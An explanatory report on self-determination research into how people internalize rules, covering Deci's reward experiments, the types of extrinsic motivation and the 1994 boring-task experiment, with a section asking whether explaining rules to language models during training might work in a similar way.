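# Giving reasons for rules: self-determination research on internalization, and what it can say about training language models

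## Background: why people do things they do not enjoy

Internalization is the process by which a person takes in a rule or value from outside and begins to regulate their own behaviour by it. It matters most for rules that require something tedious. Supervision can get people to follow such a rule, but when no one is supervising, whether they follow it depends on their own motivation.

Hand hygiene in hospitals gives an idea of the size of the problem. Intensive-care staff have to disinfect their hands before and after touching a patient, many times a shift. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022) fitted two rooms of a São Paulo intensive care unit with electronic dispensers and infrared sensors, and also had doctors count by eye for up to fifteen minutes a day. In the second half of 2020, the electronic system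 recorded hand disinfection on 70.6% of the occasions that called for it when one of these doctors was in the room, and on 40.3% of more than 26,000 such occasions when no observer was there. The doctors wore uniform and told anyone who asked that they were looking for problems in the unit, so the staff apparently never learned that the doctors were counting hand disinfection.

Casaroto and colleagues attribute the difference to the Hawthorne effect, the change in people's behaviour when they know someone is watching. Their study covered only two rooms in one hospital, and the equipment caused many problems. But the same article cites a larger American quality-improvement project from 2009 in which hospitals reported 85% compliance from direct observation, while more accurate methods put it at 48%.

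Presumably these doctors and nurses knew the rule and agreed with its purpose. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory from the 1970s onward to explain what else people need before they follow such a rule of their own accord. They argue that people can come to endorse even a dull or unwelcome rule if they get a meaningful reason for it, if whoever is asking acknowledges how they feel about it, and if nobody pressures them. Some developers of AI language models now explain rules to their models as well as training them to obey, hoping that the models will come to endorse the rules in a similar way.

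### Interest, and what to do without it

Self-determination theory starts by distinguishing intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. People are intrinsically motivated when they do something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for a separate result, such as pay, approval, relief from guilt or protecting a patient from infection.

Motivation is extrinsic when an activity serves a further end, whether or not the person does it willingly. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996), in *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning*, imagine a girl who gives up her weekend to study for a biology exam because she is eager to become a vet. She studies gladly, but her motivation is still extrinsic because studying is a means to that goal. A classmate who studies the same textbook because her parents insist is also extrinsically motivated, but she skims the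 pages and takes in little. Most of the research on internalization concerns this difference in attitude towards the activity.

The motivation for following a rule about a boring activity is extrinsic almost by definition. Someone disinfecting their hands for the fortieth time in a day isn't doing it out of interest. It is sometimes possible to make a task more interesting, and teachers often try, but people have to follow the rule even when the task is still dull.

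### The reward experiments

Deci and Ryan came to this problem by studying activities that people already liked. Around 1970 most experimental psychologists were behaviourists, who explained behaviour by the rewards and punishments that followed it. On that view, paying people to do something they enjoy should make them do it more, and when the payments stop they should go back to doing it as much as they did before. Deci, then a doctoral student, predicted that they would do it less than before. Someone paid to solve puzzles may come to see the money as the reason for solving them, and feel less like the source of their own actions.

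*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes how Deci tested this. In three sessions on different days, twenty-four participants assembled three-dimensional shapes from the pieces of a Soma puzzle. Midway through each session, the experimenter left the room on a pretext for eight minutes. Participants could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else they liked, while someone secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Psychologists call this a free-choice period, and it became the standard measure in the field. In the second session, one group received $1 for each puzzle solved. In the third, the experimenter told that group that the money had run out. Free-choice time on the puzzles fell in both groups between the first and third sessions, and it fell further in the group that had been paid.

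Two companion experiments supported the same conclusion. At a college newspaper, Deci paid one of two four-person teams 50 cents for each headline they wrote. After the payments ended, the unpaid team kept getting faster, but the paid team barely did. When Deci repeated the puzzle experiment with praise instead of money, the participants who received praise stayed interested, while the others lost some interest.

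These results are weak by themselves, and the case rests on later studies. The difference in the first experiment was only marginally significant, and Ryan and colleagues, one of whom is the theory's co-founder, concede that a paper with such small samples would very likely not be published today. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some schoolchildren a "good player award" for drawing, an activity the children were expected to enjoy anyway. Days later, those children spent less of their free time drawing than children who had not been told about an award.

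*Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) summarizes an analysis of 128 such experiments. Each effect is given as *d*, the difference between the averages of the rewarded and unrewarded groups, divided by the spread of scores within the groups. A negative *d* means that the reward left people less motivated than no reward would have. Tangible rewards such as money and prizes reduced free-choice behaviour (*d* = −0.34), a modest but fairly consistent effect. Unexpected rewards given after the task did no harm (*d* = 0.01), which fits Deci's explanation, because people cannot have been working for a reward they did not expect. Praise raised free-choice behaviour (*d* = 0.33), though the gain was clear only among college students, and in five studies that varied the manner of the praise, praise given in a pressuring way lowered it. The effect of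 a message seems to depend a good deal on whether people hear it as information about how they are doing or as an attempt to steer them.

In 1994 Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce had pooled much of the same literature and concluded instead that rewards do not, overall, reduce intrinsic motivation, so teachers need not avoid them. Deci and colleagues replied that this earlier analysis had miscoded studies, used unsuitable control groups and mixed boring tasks with interesting ones. Their reply lists the disagreements study by study, but they were defending their own theory. Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation* (2025), find empirical support on both sides. They suggest that a reward can get an unmotivated student started on a subject, after which learning becomes rewarding in itself because the student notices new gaps in what they know, sees more value in the topic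 and feels more able to go on. Once that loop is running, an added incentive may disrupt it. This could plausibly reconcile the findings for learning, but a similar loop is harder to imagine for hand disinfection, because people learn nothing new from repeating it for the fortieth time.

The result most useful for this report got little attention in the debate. Eleven of the experiments with a free-choice measure had tried tangible rewards on both an interesting task and a dull one. The rewards greatly reduced interest in the interesting tasks (*d* = −0.68). On the dull tasks, Deci and colleagues found a small positive effect that they could not distinguish from zero (*d* = 0.18, 95% CI −0.03 to 0.39). So paying people for dull work does not seem to reduce their interest in it, since they have little to begin with. There is also no good evidence that it creates interest that lasts after the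 pay stops. Deci and colleagues conclude that interest is the wrong aim for such tasks. One can instead hope that people internalize the task, meaning that they understand why it matters to them and take over its regulation themselves.

### Three needs, and a tendency to take in rules

In *Brick by Brick*, their own history of the theory, Ryan and Deci describe intrinsic motivation as an entry point to a broader account of how people regulate themselves. The theory expanded to cover extrinsic motivation in the mid-1980s. The idea of basic psychological needs connects the two parts.

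Deci and Ryan, in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), say that they arrived at the needs by trying to make sense of scattered findings. Experimenters had found that threats, deadlines, evaluation and surveillance lowered people's interest much as payment did, while offering a choice or acknowledging a person's feelings raised it. Deci and Ryan's explanation was that all of these events either feed or starve a small number of needs, of which they name three:

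- Competence is the need to feel effective in what one does.
- Relatedness is the need to feel connected to other people, to care for them and have them care in return.
- Autonomy is the need to act willingly, in a way that one endorses and that fits with one's values.

Deci and Ryan call an action autonomous when a person does it willingly, even if a rule requires it. Readers misunderstand this need more often than the others, because in ordinary speech "autonomy" suggests independence or freedom from rules. A nurse who gladly follows a hygiene protocol to the letter is acting autonomously. Someone who breaks a rule out of sheer defiance is not, because the rule still determines what they do: they do the opposite of what it says.

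Deci and Ryan define a need as a condition that people must have to stay psychologically healthy, as a plant must have water. Many people crave power, but it is not a need in this sense because many others live well without it. Deci and Ryan hold that the three needs are innate, that they are the same in every culture, and that nobody develops in a fully healthy way while any one of them goes unmet. This is a sweeping claim, and its truth depends heavily on how one measures healthy development. The experiments on rules and reasons require only the narrower claim that people respond differently to a request depending on whether it leaves them feeling willing, capable and respected.

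The other main assumption of Deci and Ryan's theory is that people naturally tend to take in the values and rules of the groups they live in. On this view, children actively work to make what others ask of them their own. This is more a postulate than a finding, though some evidence is consistent with it. Deci and Ryan cite a 1987 study by Chandler and Connell in which older children were more likely than younger ones to have internalized behaviour that adults had at first compelled.

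The tendency to internalize rules is natural but not automatic, and it depends on the same three needs. People more readily take in a rule from someone they feel close to. They also need to feel competent, which for Deci and Ryan includes understanding the reason for the rule as well as being able to follow it. An explanation therefore supports internalization, but it is only one of several supports. With closeness and understanding alone, a person may internalize the rule only partly and follow it out of guilt. To endorse it, they need some freedom to consider it for themselves and perhaps modify it, and heavy pressure removes that freedom.

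### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. To write an answer, it picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. At each point the model predicts the next piece, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. After trillions of these steps, the model has learned grammar, facts and habits of reasoning, because all of them help with prediction. At this stage it will continue harmful text, such as a threatening letter, as readily as harmless text, such as a recipe.

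Developers then train the model further to shape how it behaves. They can keep the prediction task but change the texts, using example conversations in which an assistant answers as they would like, or documents that describe a rule, a value or a character. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers or carries out a task, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores the result. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers call the score a reward, but it is a number used to make these adjustments, and the model receives nothing comparable to the dollar Deci paid.

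No set of training examples covers every situation in which a model will be used, so developers depend on generalization, in which behaviour learned in training carries over to situations unlike those in the examples. Suppose a developer uses a few thousand conversations to train a model to refuse requests for a customer's home address. Later the model is working alone on a company's files, and one step of the job would put customers' home addresses on a public web page. The developer can't tell from good behaviour on the training examples whether the model has learned to protect customers' privacy or only to refuse when a person in a chat asks for an address.

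Training a language model resembles the hospital case in that somebody can check conduct under some conditions and has to rely on it under others. A developer who writes out the reasons for a rule and trains the model on them, as Anthropic does with the constitution for its Claude models, hopes that the model will act on the rule's purpose in cases the wording doesn't cover. Parents and teachers explain rules with much the same hope, and psychologists have spent decades measuring when explanations have this effect. People already distinguish between models that merely comply with a value and models that hold it, but it is much less clear whether the psychological findings apply to models. Deci and Ryan attribute the effect of reasons to needs that they take to be innate in human beings, and the basic evidence comes from people who were free to stop the task and read a magazine.

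## Complying with a rule, pressuring oneself and endorsing it

People may follow the same rule for quite different reasons, and self-determination theory sorts those reasons by how fully the person has taken the rule in. Deci and colleagues imagine three biology students. One hopes to become a vet and studies gladly, another studies because her parents make her, and the third works very hard for the exam without anyone pushing her. Asked why, the third student says, "I felt like I had to, like there really was no choice." She wanted to prove herself, to be a model student and to live up to her family's standards. Deci and colleagues do not count her as truly self-regulated, because she never fully endorsed the studying.

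### Four ways of following a rule

Deci and colleagues distinguish four types of extrinsic motivation, and the three students illustrate all but the last of them.

External regulation means acting to get a reward, avoid a punishment or meet somebody's demand. The student who skims her textbook because her parents insist is an example. This is compliance in the ordinary sense, and it lasts as long as her parents keep insisting.

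Introjection means acting under pressure from oneself. The person would feel guilty or ashamed if she didn't act, or she has made her self-esteem depend on acting. The dutiful third student is an example. She has taken in the demand and now pressures herself to meet it, so no one else has to, but she has not accepted it as her own. Deci and colleagues describe such a regulation as "within the person but external to the self".

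Identification means doing an activity because one sees its value for oneself or for something one cares about. The would-be vet wants to know biology because she wants to treat animals.

Integration goes further because the accepted value also fits with the person's other values and her sense of who she is. Deci and colleagues say the story of the would-be vet has too little detail to show whether she has reached integration. We would need to know how her studying fits with the other things she cares about.

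The same distinctions apply when a school bans phones in class and a student keeps hers in her bag for the whole lesson.

| Type | Why she leaves the phone in her bag | What would make her take it out |
|---|---|---|
| External regulation | The teacher confiscates phones. | A teacher who doesn't bother to enforce the rule |
| Introjection | She would think less of herself if she gave in and looked. | No longer feeling guilty about it |
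| Identification | She follows the lesson better without it, and she wants to learn the subject. | Coming to doubt that it helps her learn |
| Integration | She wants to learn, and giving people and work her full attention is part of how she tries to live. She puts the phone away at dinner too. | A change in her wider values |

If a substitute teacher ignores phones for a day, only the externally regulated student has a reason to change her behavior. This makes it hard to distinguish introjection from acceptance of a rule by watching what people do. A hidden sensor like the ones in the São Paulo hospital can reveal who disinfects their hands only when a doctor is in the room, but it can't distinguish a nurse who does it out of guilt from one who does it because she cares about the patient.

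A student who knows what the rule is for and one who follows it out of guilt might act differently in a case that the rule's author did not foresee. Suppose a student at the back can't read a diagram on the teacher's screen, but could photograph it with her phone and enlarge it. If she knows what the rule is for, she can judge whether this would defeat its purpose, whereas if she follows it out of guilt, she has only the prohibition to go by.

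### What schoolchildren said about their reasons

In *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*, Ryan and Connell (1989) developed the first questionnaire for telling these motives apart. They asked children in interviews why they did their homework and classwork, tried to answer questions in class and tried to do well at school. From the answers they compiled a list of reasons, which other children rated from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (very true). "Because I'll get in trouble if I don't" is an external reason. Avoiding feeling ashamed of oneself is an introjected reason, wanting to understand the subject is an identified one, and "because it's fun" is intrinsic. The list has no integrated reasons, because Ryan and his colleagues thought children of this age would rarely have developed them.

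The children were in grades three to six at city, suburban and country schools in upstate New York. Those who more strongly endorsed either introjected or identified reasons said that they tried harder at school, while external reasons had no relation to effort. In all three samples, worry and self-criticism after a failure correlated more strongly with introjected reasons than with any other kind. Identified reasons correlated with enjoying school and, in two of the samples, with being less inclined to blame the teacher.

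Ryan and Connell found that introjected reasons went with positive coping as well as poor coping. Positive coping meant that a child who had done badly tried to put right whatever had gone wrong. These findings were correlations, not comparisons between two groups of children, and most children agreed to some extent with several kinds of reason at once. Deci and colleagues later simplified the results, saying that introjected children coped badly with failure and identified children coped well.

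The wording of the questions may also explain part of the link between introjection and anxiety. A child who agrees that she would feel ashamed if she skipped her homework will probably also agree, on another questionnaire, that she feels stupid after a bad result. Ryan and Connell admit that the link between intrinsic reasons and enjoyment is "nearly tautological", and the link between introjection and anxiety could be partly tautological too.

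The adults' ratings don't have this problem, and they suggest that introjection is hard to see from outside. Mothers' ratings of how motivated their child was correlated 0.16 with the child's introjected reasons and 0.17 with identified ones, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For fathers, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.26. Teachers may have distinguished the two slightly better, since their ratings were weakly related to identified reasons (0.14) and not reliably related to introjected ones (0.07). All these correlations are small, so the adults noticed little about the children's reasons of either kind.

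Ryan and Connell also asked older and younger children about rules of conduct, such as keeping promises and not hitting people. Among 214 suburban high school students, those who endorsed identified reasons gave somewhat more weight to moral principles on a standard test of moral dilemmas (0.20), while introjected reasons were unrelated to it (−0.03). Among 268 city children, empathy correlated almost as strongly with introjected reasons (0.31) as with identified ones (0.34), so children who follow rules out of guilt can still care about other people.

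Research on health supports the idea that introjection gets results but harms the person. *Testing a Continuum Structure of Self-Determined Motivation* (Howard, Gagné and Bureau, 2017) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Ng and colleagues in which people with more introjected motivation behaved more healthily but had lower well-being. External regulation went with lower well-being and had no relation to healthy behaviour. These are correlations too, and people who already feel bad about themselves may be more prone to guilt about exercise and diet.

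### Turning the reasons into one number

Researchers often combine a person's ratings into a single score, the relative autonomy index. The usual formula is:

relative autonomy index = (2 × intrinsic) + identified − introjected − (2 × external)

Suppose two pupils, Ines and Tom, rate their reasons for doing homework from 1 to 4. Ines averages 3 on the intrinsic reasons, 4 on the identified, 2 on the introjected and 2 on the external, so her index is 6 + 4 − 2 − 4 = 4. Tom averages 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the same sets of reasons, so his is 2 + 2 − 3 − 8 = −7. The index can range from −9 to 9. The average ratings from Ryan and Connell's three main samples give an index of about −0.5. Children in those samples agreed most with identified reasons, but more with external reasons than with intrinsic ones.

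Scores from such questionnaires predict some of what people later do. Ryan and Connell cite a study in which children with a higher index remembered more of a school text in the long term, particularly when nobody had pressured them while they read it. Deci and colleagues describe a study of junior-college students by Vallerand and Bissonnette (1992). Students who were still enrolled after the first semester had begun the year with more intrinsic, identified and integrated motivation than those who had dropped out.

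A single score also hides which motive has changed. Suppose Ines begins to feel ashamed whenever she leaves her homework undone, and her introjected rating rises from 2 to 4. Her index falls from 4 to 2. It would also fall to 2 if, instead, her parents started checking her homework and her external rating rose from 2 to 3. Shame would motivate her even when nobody was watching, whereas the motive created by her parents' checks would disappear when they stopped.

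The weights are doubtful as well. Howard and colleagues report that nobody has tested them empirically. In a 2016 statistical analysis, Howard, Gagné and two others found that external regulation was roughly neutral, although the formula gives it a negative weight as large as the positive weight for intrinsic motivation. Introjection contributed positively, which seems reasonable because the questions about it often cover pride as well as shame. The four researchers advised against using the index.

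Rules pose a further difficulty. Ryan and Connell left intrinsic reasons out of their questions about conduct, since it made no sense to ask children whether they refrained from hitting people because it was fun. An index for the phone rule would also lack the intrinsic term, which has the largest positive weight.

All these measures also depend on people reporting their reasons accurately. Ryan and Connell warn that the reasons people give for an action may not have caused it. They think introjection is especially easy to misreport because it involves guilt and rigid standards that people may not recognize in themselves.

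### What people do when left alone

The free-choice period avoids this problem by measuring behaviour. Once the reward has ended and the experimenter has left the room, someone who was working only for the money has no reason to continue. If she does continue, she must have some motive of her own.

This works for money and supervision, which an experimenter can take away, but not for self-pressure, as Vansteenkiste and Deci (2003) explain in *Competitively Contingent Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*. Once a participant feels that her worth depends on doing well, the experimenter has no way to tell her that it no longer does. She may spend the whole free-choice period on the puzzles to feel better about herself, and the stopwatch will record the same time as for someone who enjoys them.

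Richard Ryan, Richard Koestner and Edward Deci had found in 1991 that this happens. They led some participants to feel that their self-worth was at stake in a task, a state psychologists call ego involvement. Those who then did badly tended to persist at the task when left alone. To separate this persistence from real interest, the experimenters compared how long people spent on the task with how interested they said they were. Among participants they expected to be intrinsically motivated, those who spent more free time on the task also reported more interest in it. Among ego-involved participants who had done badly, time and interest did not correlate.

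This method relies on a correlation across a group, so it can't show which individuals were enjoying themselves. In 1996, Johnmarshall Reeve and Deci suggested looking instead at which puzzles each person chose. Curious people should try new puzzles, while people with something to prove should go back to the ones they had trouble with.

Vansteenkiste and Deci tried both methods on 80 students at the University of Rochester. Sixteen worked on puzzles alone. The other 64 believed they were racing a student in the next room for $3, but the room was empty and the experimenters had decided in advance who would win. Of the 48 who lost, a third simply lost, a third also heard they had done better than most previous participants, and a third received $3 for doing so. The experimenter then left each student alone for six minutes with the old puzzles, two new ones and some magazines.

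Students who worked alone spent an average of 18 seconds on the old puzzles, and winners spent 7. Losers who were paid for doing well spent 78 seconds, and the other two groups of losers spent 28 and 34. Across all the students, enjoyment correlated with time on the new puzzles (0.23) but not with time on the old ones (0.05).

The results fit the theory but are not strong. A correlation of 0.23 means enjoyment accounted for about 5% of the variation in time spent on new puzzles. The planned comparison of losers with everyone else was statistically significant, but the overall test across the five groups just missed significance, and much of the difference came from the one group that was paid. The group method gave no stronger evidence, because total free-choice time correlated 0.34 with enjoyment among the winners and the students who worked alone and 0.16 among the losers, and that gap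 could easily be chance in groups of this size.

Ryan, Koestner and Deci identified a serious problem for research on rules. People who continue with a dull task after the experimenter has left may have endorsed it, or they may feel guilty about stopping. The 1994 experiment on a boring computer task uses a version of the 1991 correlation check to tell integration from introjection.

### Do the types form a single line?

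The theory places the types on a continuum of increasing autonomy, from external regulation through introjection and identification to integration, with intrinsic motivation beyond integration. Ryan and Connell reasoned that if this is right, neighbouring types should correlate more positively than distant ones. In their suburban sample, external reasons correlated 0.35 with introjected reasons, −0.13 with identified reasons and −0.30 with intrinsic reasons. The sizes differed in the city and country samples, but the order was the same.

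In *Evidence Against the Continuum Structure Underlying Motivation Measures Derived From Self-Determination Theory*, Chemolli and Gagné (2014) argued that this test was too easy to pass. They applied Ryan and Connell's statistic to several sets of correlations, and it supported the continuum every time, even though some sets plainly fitted the pattern much better than others.

Chemolli and Gagné preferred a method called Rasch analysis. If the questions on an arithmetic test all measure one ability, a pupil who can do the hard ones should nearly always get the easy ones right, and one number per pupil is enough to predict the answers, apart from random noise. Chemolli and Gagné tested whether one number per person could also predict the answers to a work motivation questionnaire and a student one. It could not, and they concluded that the questionnaires measure several separate kinds of motivation.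 The individual questions mostly fit the model, but on one of their measures of fit, about 22% of the workers and 15% of the students gave answers too erratic for it, so these people's single scores meant little.

Marylène Gagné also co-wrote the largest study supporting the continuum. She, Howard and Bureau collected correlations from 486 samples, covering more than 205,000 people and thirteen questionnaires about work, school, sport and exercise. They plotted the types of motivation as points in space, with strongly correlated types close together, to see how many dimensions the arrangement needed. A single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the structure, and the types fell along it in almost exactly the order that Deci and Ryan had proposed.

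That figure is less decisive than it sounds. With only a handful of types, there are few points to fit, and Howard and colleagues call the technique exploratory. The correlations also varied a great deal between samples, and country, age, gender and area of life explained little of the variation.

Introjection lay about halfway between external regulation and identification, although researchers usually group it with external regulation as "controlled" motivation. Integration did not have a distinct position, because it correlated so highly with identification and intrinsic motivation that people answering the questions hardly seemed to distinguish them. Howard and colleagues conclude that psychologists should either drop integration from the theory or find a better way of measuring it. Questionnaires therefore provide little support for the theory's account of integration, the fullest kind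 of internalization, and claims about it need other evidence.

Later work has mostly favoured a compromise. For *Evaluating the Dimensionality of Self-Determination Theory's Relative Autonomy Continuum*, Sheldon, Osin and colleagues (2017) wrote a new 24-item questionnaire and gave it to American and Russian samples. According to Howard and colleagues, Sheldon's team found nearly the same arrangement of types, with a hint of a second dimension that may reflect how much effort or self-control each type takes. *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 344 student samples by Howard, Bureau and colleagues, attributes the effects of each type partly to how autonomous it is and partly to features specific to that type.

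The two sides were partly answering different questions. Howard, Gagné and Bureau found that the types have a consistent order on average, while Chemolli and Gagné found that a single number can't describe many people individually. Someone may follow a rule both because she sees its point and because she fears being caught, and a single position on the line would misdescribe her. This is a good reason to be wary of the relative autonomy index, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between pressuring oneself to follow a rule and endorsing it.

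### Why the types are not stages

The line from external regulation to integration orders the types by how autonomous they are. The theory allows people to move along it in that direction. A child may start doing homework because her parents insist and later come to see its value. But nothing in the definitions requires a person to pass through the types in turn. A student who already finds phones distracting could agree with the ban on the day the school announces it, without first going through a period of fear or guilt.

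Not everyone who introjects a rule comes to endorse it. Deci and colleagues describe introjection as the result of internalization that has been hindered and left incomplete. The dutiful biology student might go on studying out of obligation for the rest of her education. Internalization also does not produce intrinsic motivation, which is at the far end of the line. Someone who fully endorses a rule about hand disinfection may be as bored by it as ever.

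The data don't show people moving from one type of motivation to the next. Ryan and Connell did not track how individual children's reasons changed over time, and Howard, Gagné and Bureau pooled correlations between types of motivation across people. To test whether a reason moves someone from compliance or guilt towards endorsement, researchers need an experiment in which some people get the reason and others do not.

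## The 1994 experiment on a boring computer task

Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, gave university students a task that hardly anyone would do for fun, varied how the experimenter introduced it, and recorded what the students did once they were free to stop. Most earlier experiments in the field had measured people's interest in activities they already liked. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) described the results of the 1994 experiment before the paper came out and called it an initial laboratory experiment on internalization.

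### The dots and the three supports

Students searched a computer screen for dots of light that appeared at random, and pressed a key whenever they saw one. The task had to be dull because someone who keeps solving puzzles after the experimenter leaves may simply like puzzles. Very few people like looking for dots, so a student who continues probably has another motive.

Deci and his co-authors varied three things in the introduction. Some students heard a rationale about concentration, which began "Doing this activity has been shown to be useful" and used air traffic controllers as an example. With some students, the experimenter acknowledged how they might feel about such a boring task, much as Richard Koestner and others had done in 1984 when setting limits on children's behaviour. Finally, some students heard the request in controlling language, such as "you should", while others heard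 wording that stressed their choice.

Every student did the same task, but each of these three supports could be present or absent, which made eight combinations. Students given all three heard why the task might be worth doing, that it was understandable to find it boring, and that taking part was up to them. Those without any of the supports were told only what to do, in pressuring language.

The experiment included a free-choice period in which students could keep looking for dots or stop. The researchers measured internalization by how long students kept going. Students also rated how much choice they had felt, how important the task was to them and how much they had enjoyed it, which helped show what kind of internalization had occurred.

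### What the supports changed

The more supports students received, the longer they kept working on the task in the free-choice period. In the less supportive conditions, only a minority continued. Students who received more supports also felt more choice and saw more value in the task, according to the review *Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance* (Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues, 2018).

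In 1994 Deci and colleagues concluded that all three supports promote internalization. Vansteenkiste and colleagues compare the conditions only by number of supports, which doesn't show what each support contributed. In theory the contributions could differ. For example, a good explanation might convince someone that a job matters but still leave them feeling pushed into it.

Psychologists sometimes leave out the rationale when they describe the experiment. In a 1996 review, Deci, a co-author of the experiment, and his colleagues credit the gain in internalization to the emphasis on choice and the acknowledgment of feelings. They don't mention the rationale, probably because they were writing about support for autonomy. Still, the omission is a reason for caution in citing the experiment as proof that reasons work.

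The size of these effects is also hard to judge, because the abstract of the 1994 paper and the later accounts by Deci and by Vansteenkiste and colleagues report only the direction of each effect. They do not include the number of students, the average times, the statistical tests or any correlation sizes. Three supports might have added twenty seconds or several minutes to the time a student spent on the dots.

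### Reading a motive from a correlation

Time on the task can't by itself distinguish endorsement from guilt, as Ryan, Koestner and Deci had found in *Ego-involved persistence* (1991). Their ego-involved participants spent less free time on the task than other participants after praise, but tended to spend more after no feedback or feedback that did not confirm they had done well. This makes sense if they were working to prove something, because those who had been praised no longer needed to.

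The 1994 experiment applied the same idea to a dull task. If a student carries on because she has come to see the task as worthwhile, how long she continues should depend on how worthwhile she finds it and how willingly she took it on. Among such students, time spent on the dots should therefore correlate positively with ratings of choice and importance.

Another student might carry on because he would feel bad about stopping. The harder he presses himself, the longer he continues, and the more likely he is to feel that he has little choice and to enjoy the task less. In a group of students like him, those who spend the most time on the dots should give the lowest ratings, so the correlation should be negative.

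Deci and colleagues report that time on the task correlated positively with felt choice, personal importance and enjoyment in the supportive conditions, and negatively with all three in the more controlling conditions. They concluded that students who internalized the task tended to integrate it in the supportive conditions and to introject it in the more controlling ones.

In this invented example, two groups persist equally but show opposite correlations between persistence and felt choice. Each group has five students, who spend between 0 and 4 minutes on the dots and rate how much choice they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

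| Minutes on the dots | Felt choice, supportive introduction | Felt choice, controlling introduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Average: 2 | Average: 4 | Average: 4 |

A stopwatch would find no difference between these groups, and neither would a comparison of average ratings. To get the correlation, we take each student's distance from the average on both measures and multiply the two. In the supportive group the student who stopped at once is 2 minutes below the average time and 1 point below the average rating, which gives (−2) × (−1) = 2. The five products are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2, and they add up to 8. We then divide by a number that reflects how spread out the times and ratings are:

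r = 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8

Each 10 is the sum of the squared distances from the average, one for minutes and one for ratings. In the controlling group the products are −2, −2, 0, −2 and −2, so *r* is −0.8. If every student in that group had felt less free and given a rating one point lower, the average would drop to 3 but the correlation would still be −0.8. The test therefore provides information that the averages don't.

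### How far the correlations can be trusted

Deci and colleagues report negative correlations in the controlling conditions, but Vansteenkiste and colleagues later write that the persistence of students in those conditions was "disconnected" from how they felt about the task and how much they valued it, which sounds more like a correlation of zero. A zero correlation would mean only that something other than valuing the task kept these students going. If the correlation was negative, the students who felt least free tended to go on longest, which is much better evidence of inner pressure.

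It takes a fair number of people to tell a negative correlation from no correlation. If a group of 25 has a correlation of −0.30, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.62 to 0.11. The group would need about 44 people before a correlation of that size was reliably below zero. Showing that two groups differ takes fewer people per group, about 24 in each for correlations of 0.30 and −0.30. So a fairly small experiment could show that supports change the relation between feeling and behaviour without settling whether the relation in the controlling conditions was really negative.

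The problem is worse because only a minority persisted without support. Suppose ten students heard a controlling introduction. Eight stop at once and rate their felt choice at 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The other two continue for five minutes and give ratings of 2 and 3. The correlation between felt choice and time spent is −0.67, but if the student who answered 2 had answered 6, it would be 0.21. When most people spend no time on the task, the few who continue largely determine the correlation, and one unusual person among them can reverse its sign.

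Sorting students by the number of supports they received can also create a correlation that has nothing to do with their motives. The group with one support includes both students who got only the rationale and students who got only the non-controlling wording. If the rationale did more to keep students at the task and the wording did more to make them feel free, students in the combined group who spent longer on the dots would tend to feel less choice, even if time and choice were unrelated within each set. This could explain the negative correlation between time and felt choice. It doesn't explain the negative correlation between time and importance well, because a rationale that kept students at the task would probably have done so by making the task seem more important. The correlation with importance is therefore more informative.

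### Other explanations for the pattern

Even if the correlations are sound, external regulation, rather than introjection, could have produced the negative ones. A student who has just heard "you should" from an experimenter may suspect that she is still supposed to work after the experimenter leaves. If she continues for that reason, she is obeying a demand, which is external regulation. She would also feel little choice and enjoy the task less, and she would probably continue longer if she felt the demand more strongly. The free-choice period is meant to rule this out by removing the demand, but it works only if participants believe the demand is gone.

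The 1991 experiments suggest a way to separate the two motives. Before leaving the room, the experimenter could tell half the students that they had done well. Students who were trying to prove something to themselves should then stop sooner, as the ego-involved participants did. Students who thought they were still supposed to be working would have much less reason to stop after the praise.

The persistence might also have caused the ratings. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people who do something dull without much outside pressure tend to justify it by deciding that it was worthwhile. Students who felt free to stop but kept going would have had more to justify the longer they continued. Students under pressure had a ready excuse, so the extra minutes could simply have bored them. This would produce a positive correlation between persistence and ratings in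 the first group and a negative one in the second, even if no student continued because she valued the task. An experimenter can guard against this by collecting the ratings before the free-choice period.

The positive correlations have a separate problem, because ratings of choice, importance and enjoyment don't measure whether a value fits with a person's other values, as integration requires. A student who thought the dots would help her concentrate, but never considered how this fitted with the rest of her life, would at most have identified with the task, yet her answers would look the same as if she had integrated its value. The results are better evidence for a difference between endorsing a task and pressuring oneself to do it than for integration.

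Enjoyment is the hardest of the three ratings to explain by internalization, since people can internalize a task and still find it boring. Yet in the supportive conditions, the students who persisted longer also enjoyed the task more. Perhaps people mind boredom less when they have agreed to a task. Or perhaps a few students liked the dots and felt free to continue in the relaxed conditions, in which case the positive correlation reflects ordinary intrinsic motivation. But that would not explain why students with more supports persisted longer on average, unless the supports also made the task more enjoyable, so internalization remains the more natural explanation of the overall result.

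### A few minutes of dots and a lasting rule

A free-choice period lasts minutes. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues think internalization can happen this fast, at least in older children and adults, who may be ready to introject or integrate a new regulation directly. But whether someone has taken in a rule matters mostly over weeks and years, and introjection may work comparatively well in a short test. Vansteenkiste and colleagues cite studies in which people with more introjected motivation put in more effort at the start but were more likely to drop out over the longer term. A student who feels guilty about stopping may look for dots for five minutes, but it's much less clear that he would come back to the task the following week.

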